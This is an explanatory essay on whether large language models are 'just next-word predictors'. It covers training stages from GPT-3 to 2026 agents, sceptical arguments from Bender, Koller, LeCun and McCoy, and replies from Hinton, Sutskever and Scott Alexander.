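# "Just Next-Word Predictors": How Scientists First Judged Large Language Models, and How Expert Opinion Changed

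## What a language model does, and what the phrase "next-word predictor" claims

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The public came to know LLMs through ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. LLMs also underlie Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Many scientists dismissed the early chatbots as programs that only predict the next word. From 2025 on, a number of computational biologists, mathematicians and others said publicly that they had changed their minds, while some of their colleagues had not.

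"Next-word predictor" has an exact technical meaning, which fits some language models better than others. People who use the phrase usually mean more by it than the technical definition.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

LLMs work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. In *Large Genomics Models* (2026), a University of Toronto lecture on AI for drug discovery, Maddison splits the sentence "The drug binds to the receptor" into eight tokens, dividing "binds" into "bind" and "s" and "receptor" into "recept" and "or". Meta's Llama 3 model, released in 2024, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

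Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The drug binds to", it might give "the" a probability of 0.5, "its" and "a" smaller probabilities, and "Tuesday" a probability near zero. To write a chatbot's reply, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

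Training uses existing text, so the right continuation is already there to compare with. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next:

loss = −ln p(actual next token, given the preceding tokens)

If the text continues with "the" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If the text continues with a token to which the model gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Giving the right token a probability of 1 would make the loss zero, while spreading probability evenly over Llama 3's 128,000 tokens would make it about 11.8 every time. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. If an internal arrangement that captures some grammar or pharmacology lowers the loss, training tends to strengthen it, even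 though nobody writes the rules of either subject into the network.

Researchers often convert the average loss into "perplexity", its exponential. The two losses above average 2.65, which gives a perplexity of about 14, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported a perplexity of 20.5 on a standard collection of English text, compared with 35.8 for the best earlier model under the same conditions. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word that requires following the whole passage, GPT-3's perplexity fell to 1.92 when the prompt included some worked examples. This means the model typically gave the right word a probability of about one half. The difficulty of predicting the next word therefore varies widely. Often several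 words would do equally well, but sometimes only one fits, and finding it takes some grasp, or some substitute for a grasp, of everything before it.

### From GPT-3 to the agents of 2026

Developers have added to this basic training in stages, so an opinion about "AI" means little unless the reader knows which stage of model the speaker had tried.

| From about | Kind of system | Examples | What shapes its output |
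|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Pretrained model | GPT-3 | Existing text |
| 2022 | Post-trained chatbot | InstructGPT, ChatGPT | Also human examples and rankings |
| Late 2024 | Reasoning model | o1, DeepSeek-R1 | Also rewards for correct answers |
| 2025 | Agent | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | Also the results of its own actions |

The phrase describes pretraining exactly. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as computing power grew. The largest model could also do things nobody had trained it for separately, such as three-digit arithmetic and translation. It answered 64.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, from an instruction alone.

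A purely pretrained model is still awkward to use, because it continues a request instead of fulfilling it. Maddison gives the prompt "Could you do me a big favour?", for which a likely continuation on the internet is a refusal from someone too busy. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. The model continued with an invented passage about "the first president ever to resign under fire". This example illustrates how such models respond, but it is a poor guide to how much they know, as GPT-3's trivia score suggests. Piper herself notes that GPT-2 was weak.

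Post-training turned a model that continues text into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI did this. The company hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should use only information from the input, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%.

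OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same procedure. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) compared it with the earlier model, InstructGPT, on a question about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was excited to be there, while ChatGPT wrote that he had died in 1506. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, partly because this kind of training had "no source of truth". Human raters reward answers that look right to them. The first version of ChatGPT, which scientists tested on their own subjects, had this weakness.

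Reasoning models are trained on whether their answers are correct, at least where a computer can check them. The first was o1, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot without this training, solved 12%. OpenAI did not publish its method in detail, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did so for its own model four months later.

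DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a pretrained model and gave it no human examples of reasoning at all. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a simple program checked the final result of each. (A further reward, left out here, went to answers in the required format.) The training procedure then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

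Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1 each, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right answer scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +3.87, so a success counts for more when it is rarer. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring answers and lowers the probability of those in low-scoring ones. Over 10,400 such steps, the model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer and began to revisit earlier steps, often after the word "wait".

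Training on correctness affects how well the word "predictor" fits. The network still outputs a probability for each possible next token. In pretraining, that probability estimates what a writer would have put next. After training on correctness, it partly reflects which tokens have tended to lead to right answers, even if no human text continues that way. This training works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. Much of experimental science has no such quick check. DeepSeek-AI found that the model with only this training did poorly at general writing and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, so the version for public use went through further rounds of training that included human-style examples.

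An LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", according to the definition Willison (2025) accepted in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* after collecting 211 competing ones. The model writes a request, such as to run a certain program. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The loop repeats until the task is done or the software reaches a limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, distinguishes agents, which choose their own next step, from "workflows", in which a programmer sets the order of steps in advance. At every step, an agent gets what Anthropic calls "ground truth" from its surroundings, such as an error message or a failed test. The same guide warns that mistakes can compound over a long run.

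Piper describes how a video game that Piper was modifying with Claude crashed. Piper told Claude only that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop, and Claude found the file, read the message and repaired the code. One reader replied that Claude had added a feature to a program but also introduced several bugs, some of which took so long to trace that the help was at best break-even. These two anecdotes from early 2026 are weak evidence about reliability, but they show that people were by then arguing about whether the finished work was any good, rather than whether a sentence sounded plausible.

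The models of late 2026 combine all these stages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the technical document released with them in June 2026, describes pretraining followed by "substantial post-training" and says the model outputs only text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, credits the model to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and work on alignment. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's strongest public model can work on a loosely defined problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. Like GPT-3, it does this by emitting tokens.

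### The other "language models" in biology

Computational biologists also use "language model" for networks trained on biological data instead of English text. *Large Language Models In Biology* (2026), a tutorial from FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, lists about a dozen of them, for proteins, DNA and single cells. "Biological foundation model" is a clearer name for these networks.

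The developers of ESM2, a protein model, took about 65 million protein sequences, hid 15% of the amino acids and trained the network to restore them from the context on both sides. ESM2 is therefore not strictly a next-token predictor. Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025, is one, because it treats every base (A, C, G or T) as a token and learned to predict the next base from up to a million earlier ones. The largest version trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Biologists can use Evo 2 to judge a mutation by comparing the probabilities it gives to the sequence with and without the change. Other models, such as scGPT and Geneformer, learned from measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells.

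None of these models can read a paper, explain a method or write an analysis script on request. A chatbot can attempt all three, but what it learned about biology came mostly from text that people wrote. The two kinds of model therefore succeed and fail for different reasons, and computational biologists often hold opposite views of them. A biologist who says that language models have disappointed in single-cell biology may well mean scGPT, and may still use Claude every day.

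### Three claims in one phrase

Calling a text model "just a next-word predictor" can mean that developers trained it to predict the next word. It can also mean that the model will therefore never be able to do certain things, such as solve a new problem, or that it understands nothing. Critics often conflate these claims, sometimes under the label "stochastic parrot". Piper criticized a June 2025 essay in *The Atlantic* by Tyler Austin Harper, who described LLMs as making statistical guesses about the next word and concluded that they "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". By Piper's account, Harper then used the essay to argue against the claim that AI would soon transform employment. That argument depends on what LLMs can do, which does not follow from their training task or a lack of understanding without further argument.

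The phrase accurately describes how GPT-3 was trained, but it is incomplete for every model since. Piper goes further and argues that today's assistants are not simply next-token predictors, because almost all their intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages of training. The reader with the buggy program objected that every LLM is one at every stage, because post-training only shifts the probabilities and nearly all the information is already in the pretrained model. Much of this disagreement is about what "predictor" means. The reader is right that the models still output probabilities for the next token, and Piper is right that the later stages train towards a different target. But Piper probably overstates how much of the ability comes from those stages, since GPT-3 could translate and do sums before anyone post-trained it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token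 Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), argues instead that even an accurate account of the training task does not describe what happens inside the trained network.

Whether the models understand anything depends heavily on what one means by understanding, and some people who deny it have conscious experience in mind. A system can also do a task well without understanding it, as a pocket calculator does when it multiplies faster than any mathematician. The claim about ability is easier to test. It implies that some tasks will stay out of reach, and a scientist can try those tasks on a named model at a known date. Many scientists later reversed themselves on this claim, and most of what follows concerns it.

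Three kinds of expert have given opinions on it. Domain experts specialise in the science concerned, such as structural biology or number theory. They can tell whether an answer is right and whether it was hard to find, but their view of AI may be based on a few hours with a two-year-old model. AI researchers know how developers train the systems and how fast the scores are rising, but they are less able to judge whether a high score on biology questions would be useful in a laboratory. Forecasters specialise in neither. They estimate the probability that an event will happen by a given date, and the best of them, called superforecasters, have a record of accuracy from earlier tournaments. Their opinions are the easiest to check afterwards. One common scoring rule uses the same formula that developers use to train language models. Under this rule, a forecaster who gave a 1% probability to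 something that then happened gets a penalty of 4.6.

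## The argument that predicting words sets a limit on ability

The argument for such a limit is older than ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. They wrote about models such as GPT-2 and Google's BERT, which learned to restore hidden words, and they defined a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of characters or words.

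### The octopus test

Bender and Koller call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as a link between form and something outside language, and treat it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. They define understanding as working out i from e, as when someone hears "Open the window!" and works out what the speaker wants. A language model's training data contain many expressions but no intents, so they argue that even unlimited text could not teach the model which intent belongs with which expression.

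Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only need to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions. The octopus has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to praise messages with similar wording, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, because A reads meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue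 that the octopus fails here, because useful advice requires connecting words to things.

They put the bear question to GPT-2, and one continuation was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also gave it the words "Three plus five equals", and none of five continuations had the correct answer, eight. They argued that this arithmetic problem was beyond "any pure LM", not just GPT-2.

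That prediction about ability failed the same year, when GPT-3 did three-digit sums after pretraining alone. The bear example is also less decisive than it looks, because a telegraph carries only words, and the octopus need not recognise a stick to send good advice about one. Bender and Koller reply that people keep forming new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system without access to meaning can only memorise. But the rule for carrying a digit covers infinitely many sums, and a network could in principle learn it from written examples.

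Bender and Koller made two concessions that matter more now than they did in 2020. The first concerns another thought experiment, in which a model reads all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without ever seeing one run, and then has to execute a program. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input, and Bender and Koller accepted that a learner able to recognise such tests would have partial access to meaning. Second, they exempted systems that are later trained on other tasks, and they mentioned dialogues with marks for success as a possible source of meaning. The human rankings used to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT look much like such marks, and rewards for correct answers resemble them even more closely. The argument in its strict form therefore covers GPT-3 but arguably none of the chatbots that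 scientists went on to use.

### The "stochastic parrots" paper

The best-known phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrots", comes from a paper that is mostly about other problems with large models. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned about the energy that ever larger models consume, training collections too big to document, and the biases that models absorb from the web. The models they list, which all predate InstructGPT, range from BERT, with 340 million parameters, to Google's Switch-C, with 1.6 trillion, and include GPT-3.

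"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" explains why people mistake a language model's output for meaningful text. Readers automatically imagine who wrote a text and what that person wanted to convey, even when nobody wrote it. A model has no such intent, the paper argues, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so the coherence that readers find must come from the readers. The model stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, according to probabilities about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

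As evidence, the paper cites experiments in which high scores vanished once researchers removed accidental clues from a test. Bender and Koller describe one in which BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments until researchers added negated copies of the questions so that single words no longer gave away the answer. Its score then fell to chance. This is good evidence that BERT had found a shortcut, but it applies to one model and one test, and researchers have to repeat such checks on each new model.

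The paper asks what anyone would have learned about building machine understanding if a large model could "cheat its way through" tests meant to require it. This claim sets no limit on scores, so it is compatible with high ones. It was mainly later users of the phrase who turned it into a forecast that the models would fail.

### Chomsky on explanation

Bender and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, who warned that researchers who treat language models as convenient technology give up on theoretical insight into the task. Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made a broader complaint of this kind in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay from March 2023. They argued that ChatGPT only describes and predicts, while intelligence consists largely in explanatory conjectures about what could and could not be the case. For example, a person who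 drops an apple can describe its fall and predict that the next apple will fall too, but an explanation adds that any such object would fall and that gravity is the cause. Chomsky and his co-authors also held that such programs are equally able to learn real languages and ones that no human child could acquire, so their success reveals little about human language.

The point about human language concerns linguistics as a science, and it could be right even if the models could do every practical task. The point about explanation limits ability only if a system that predicts text cannot produce correct explanations. That claim needs its own argument, because scientific writing is full of explanations and statements about what would happen under other conditions. A model that predicts such writing well has to get many of them right, whatever internal processes it uses (the next section covers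 the evidence on those processes).

### LeCun's error formula

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, offered an argument that needs no theory of meaning. In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, pictured all possible sequences of tokens as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any given token leaves the smaller tree. If e is the same at every step, and the errors are independent and beyond repair, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

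P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

For e = 0.01 and n = 500, this is about 0.7%. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In the same slides, he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things these models are not good for.

One reason to expect errors to persist is that a model generating an answer continues its own text, including any mistakes, and pretraining on human text gives it little practice at that. Researchers call this exposure bias. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument, in which later tokens never undo an earlier error.

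Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is fine but the assumptions can be disputed. LeCun was open about them. His slide for a seminar at New York University included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun also called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

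The assumption that errors cannot be corrected makes the largest difference. The table keeps e at 0.01 and changes only what happens after an error.

| After an error | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| The model catches and fixes nine errors in ten at once | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| The model returns to the right track with probability 0.09 at each later token | 90% | 90% | 90% |

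If a language model fixes nine in ten of its errors and never recovers from the rest, its answers can be ten times as long for the same chance of being correct, but that chance still falls towards zero as they get longer. As an alternative to LeCun's formula, Miranda proposes a two-state model in which the language model can return to the right track at any later point. If it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and a 9% chance of returning when it is off track, the probability that it ends on track settles at 90% as the answer gets longer. Whether LeCun's formula or Miranda's model applies depends partly on what counts as correct. A false start ruins the answer if every line has to be right, even if the language model retracts it two lines later, but it can still recover if only the result matters, as with a working program.

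How often models recover from errors seems to depend on whether something outside the model checks the work. A proof checker such as Lean rejects invalid steps, so the software can go back and try another. Miranda proposed measuring which formula fits such systems, but had no results to report in May 2026. Models seem to correct themselves less reliably without a checker. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models visibly changed their plan partway through a minority of answers, and that those answers were typically less accurate than the rest. Models may change course mainly on harder questions, which would explain some of the difference, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a long chain of reasoning corrects itself.

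If errors are not independent, a long answer may be more or less likely to be correct than if they were. With e = 0.01, answers of 500 tokens contain five errors on average. If the errors cluster, so that one answer in ten contains fifty and the others contain none, 90% of answers are flawless. But an error that stays in the text may cause further errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model in which the failure rate grows by a factor of (1 + c) at each step, where c is the strength of this effect. If c were 0.005, a failure rate of 0.1% at the start would reach 1.2% by the 500th step. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not estimate c from data.

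The error rate is also unlikely to be constant. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected studies suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens, such as factual claims and logical turning points, account for most of the risk, while grammar and context largely determine the rest. This concentration does not by itself make long answers more reliable. If the same five expected errors fall on 45 risky tokens instead of 500 ordinary ones, the chance of a flawless answer is still only 0.5%. Reliability improves if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but they acknowledge that nobody had yet measured all the quantities in their model together. They also cite a finding that is hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument. When researchers had a model solve school mathematics problems several times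 and took the most common answer, its score rose by 17.9 percentage points. Such voting helps when the attempts go wrong in different ways, but not when the model lacks a fact, because then every attempt tends to fail in the same way.

The formula is best read as a correct description of a system that never detects its mistakes. Such a system would need e to be below 0.0007% to have an even chance of completing 100,000 tokens without an error. Agents that work for days have very probably gained more from checking and correcting their work than from accuracy that high. LeCun's list of weaknesses has held up poorly. By late 2026, language models routinely used tools and solved research-level mathematics problems, although they still produced one token at a time.

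LeCun has not changed his mind about the approach. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023) records his prediction in May 2023 that models of this kind would have a very short shelf life. After he spoke at Brown University in April 2026, the university reported that he still saw them as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence (Brown University, 2026). By then his company AMI Labs had raised over $1 billion to build "world models", which learn from images, video and other data as well as text.

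### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues, then mostly at Princeton, provided the best experimental support for the sceptics in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Autoregression means producing each token from the ones before it. The group asked how next-word training would still affect a model when people use it for other purposes. They compared these effects to human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. They predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter.

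A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the method for decoding it is the same whether or not the message makes sense. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They made less likely versions by swapping in odd words, and the least likely ones by also shuffling the order. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the unlikely ones. It spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so poor spelling was not the cause.

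The explanation uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first factor on the right should determine the answer. But a trained network only estimates that factor, and it gives wrong outputs some probability. Suppose its estimate is 100 times higher for the right sentence than for a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times more common in English. Multiplying the two factors then makes the wrong sentence 10 times more probable than the right one.

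The models also did worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. People on the internet often hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, while a shift of 12 is over a hundred times rarer. GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the researchers asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

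McCoy and colleagues claimed that some tasks are harder than others for language models, but said explicitly that they were not calling any task impossible. Most of their tests did not ask for intermediate steps. Even so, the finding matters for research, where the right answer is sometimes one that few people would have written. A model with this bias would tend to replace that answer with a more conventional one that still reads well.

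A year later, the group repeated part of the study on a preview version of the reasoning model o1 (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). The model's accuracy on the cipher still varied widely, from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's result on likely sentences. The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. The difference came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also tended to use more tokens when the right answer was unlikely.

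These results fit the idea that pretraining leaves a lasting bias and that later training reduces it. McCoy and colleagues suggested that components that run Python code might help. An agent can run such code, and a program that shifts letters works the same way whether or not the message makes sense. The bias can then remain in the model without affecting the result. The bias probably matters more for questions that no program can settle, such as which of two interpretations of an experiment is more plausible.

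### What Bender claims now

By 2025 the dispute over meaning was partly about what would count as evidence. On 25 March, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had led a 2023 paper arguing that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. According to Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that a chatbot's output makes sense to people only because they supply the meaning themselves. She called the claim that a chatbot understands extraordinary, and said nobody can verify it while companies keep the training data hidden. Bubeck replied that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" and that people can judge it only by probing a system at length. He pointed to the models' progress from high-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone, and concluded that they are both parrot and spark.

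Neither of them accepted benchmarks as proof of understanding. Bender's request for open data is reasonable, because without it outsiders often cannot tell whether the answer was in a model's training data. The request matters less for problems that nobody had solved before, since no text contained the solution. Bender has also told TIME that a machine-learning system cannot learn what is not in its training data, and that anyone who thinks otherwise is "expecting magic". This claim comes close to setting a limit on ability, but the limit depends on what counts as being in the data. A proof can be absent from the training text even though every technique it uses is there.

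Bender restated her position in May 2026. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) writes that the phrase "stochastic parrot" was an attempt to make vivid what large language models do when people use them to produce text. The 2021 paper dates from two years before ChatGPT, when people mostly used such models for purposes other than producing text. Bender says she has never called "AI" a stochastic parrot, because she rejects "AI" as a name for any technology. She also objects when people report her as saying that a model is "just" a stochastic parrot, because "just" implies a scale, perhaps of functionality, on which the model ranks low. Read this way, the phrase describes how models produce text and does not predict what they will fail to do, which is a narrower meaning than many scientists gave it.

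Others have separated the metaphor from questions of ability more openly. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, calls the phrase a nearly perfect description of the models but also says they are plainly useful to millions of people. Its author opposes their use in schools because they are so good at sparing students effort. Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell objected mainly to being called AI sceptics and to the essay's account of their paper's aims.

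### From the training task to a limit

To conclude that the training task limits a model's ability, one has to show that some task requires what the training left out. Bender and Koller discussed a possible counterexample to their own argument, programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages without ever seeing a translation. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. The same reply could be given for almost any test of ability, so their claim about understanding cannot be used to predict what a model will fail at.

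A sceptic can supply the missing step for a particular task. A biologist might argue, for example, that predicting an experiment's result requires measurements that nobody has published. This is plausible for some experiments, and researchers can test it. But the argument has to hold for the system people use, which may also learn from rewards for correct answers, search databases and run programs. Each of these adds information that next-word prediction on existing text does not provide. Even if the biologist is right about a chatbot working from memory, an agent that can request the measurement might be able to predict the result.

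## The reply that the training task does not fix what a model can do

People give different reasons for rejecting the argument that training on next-word prediction limits what a model can do. Some say a system can predict text well only if it models what the text is about. Others say the argument confuses how a system learned with how it works now, or that developers stopped training models purely for prediction years ago. Any of these replies could be right while the others are wrong, so each has to be tested separately.

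### Prediction as a reason to learn about the world

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, does not mind the word "autocomplete", but he argues that a system has to understand what people are saying to be really good at predicting the next word. "That's the only way," he said, in a remark quoted by the statistician Andrew Gelman in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023). In his view, training a network to predict well therefore forces it to understand. One commenter on Gelman's post traced the idea to the 1970s or earlier, when researchers called language "AI-complete", meaning that nobody could solve it without solving the rest of AI.

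Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known illustration in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. In an interview transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal when the text breaks off. Sutskever argued that a model can get better at predicting the name only by getting better at following the story.

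A very small detective story makes it possible to put numbers on this:

> The thief was left-handed and knew the combination of the safe. The cook and the nephew are left-handed, while the doctor and the gardener are right-handed. Only the cook and the doctor did not know the combination. The thief was therefore the

The next word is "nephew". The table shows the loss on that word, calculated with the pretraining formula, for models that use different amounts of the text.

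| What the model uses | Probability of "nephew" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| How often the text mentions each suspect | 0.17 | 1.79 |
| Only the fact that there are four suspects | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Who is left-handed | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Who is left-handed and who knew the combination | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Choosing the name that appears most often does worse than guessing at random, because the two suspects mentioned most are both innocent. Each clue the model uses lowers the loss. If the first sentence had "right-handed" instead, the answer would be "gardener", although every name would appear as often as before. A model that gets both versions right, and also solves new puzzles with other names and clues, must be doing something equivalent to combining the clues.

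This explains why training rewards problem-solving, but it does not guarantee that a network learns to solve problems. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, moving from an even guess among four suspects to near certainty lowers the average loss by about 0.000014. Learning grammar and style lowers it much more, so a network will probably learn those first. GPT-2, for example, wrote fluent English but could not add three and five. A network may also learn a shortcut, such as ruling out the most obvious suspect because crime writers tend not to make that person the culprit.

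Gelman bases his objection on shortcuts of this kind in his own thinking. In research meetings, he writes, he often responds by association: a colleague's problem reminds him of an older one, and he talks about that. His answers are useful, but he regards the thinking behind them as shallow. Now and then he has to stop and reason step by step, which feels different. He concludes that Hinton treats two kinds of thinking as one. Introspection is weak evidence about neural networks, but another commenter pointed out that Hinton gives no reason why understanding should be the only way to predict well. Someone who is sure that ChatGPT understands nothing could just as well take its good predictions as proof that there is another way. The objection is more convincing for small talk, where many replies will do, than for the puzzle about the safe, where it is hard to name a shortcut that would still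 work if the clues changed.

A related worry is that a model trained on human writing can at best equal the people who wrote it. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this to Sutskever in 2023, Sutskever speculated that a good enough model could extrapolate from ordinary people to what a person of much greater insight would do, though "not indefinitely". AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes a firmer argument, that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. If doctors record case histories of a new disease that they do not understand, they only have to write down what happened to each patient, but a model that predicts the next line well has to pick up regularities that the doctors missed. The same is true in arithmetic. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and then write "8,633 = 89 × 97", but a model that has read as far as the equals sign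 has to find the factors. The task can therefore reward abilities that the writers lack, including some that no network manages to learn. If the numbers had hundreds of digits, for example, the model would very probably keep predicting badly.

Sutskever disputes the octopus argument's claim that text contains no link to things outside it. He says the link is weak but not absent, and calls text "a projection of the world". Networks trained only on text can tell that red is more like orange than like blue, because people's descriptions of colours reflect this. He estimates that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, too few to learn about colour without sight, but argues that a network trained on trillions of words can slowly pick up much of the same information. The example concerns how colours relate to each other, so it leaves open whether a text model could know what red looks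 like, and whether that would matter for any task carried out in text.

### Levels of description

Hinton goes further than most in thinking that people understand language in much the same way as these networks. He told R&D World that he built a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean. In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander uses this kind of comparison to argue against the phrase "next-token predictor".

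Alexander starts from predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts the next sensory input and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. On this theory, a child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". But an adult doing a sum is not thinking about the next sensation, or about reproduction, although evolution shaped the human brain by selecting for it. Alexander therefore separates the process that built a system from the procedures the system ended up with. Next-token prediction is part of the process that built the model, and its counterpart in people is the prediction of sensory input. Learning which procedures the model uses requires looking inside the network.

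Alexander gives an example from token prediction itself. A team at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. In his simplified account, a separate internal signal for each of a hundred positions would use up too much of the network, while a single signal that grew with the count would be too imprecise. The network instead stores the position as a point on a spiral curve in six dimensions and compares it with the line width by what amounts to a rotation. This method would be hard to guess from the training task, and it is very different from a table of which tokens tend to come before a line break.

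The argument refutes one particular inference, that a system trained to predict can do nothing else. If predictive coding is roughly right, human brains are also trained to predict, yet people can do mathematics. The comparison with evolution holds even if predictive coding is wrong, since selection for reproduction produced brains that can prove theorems.

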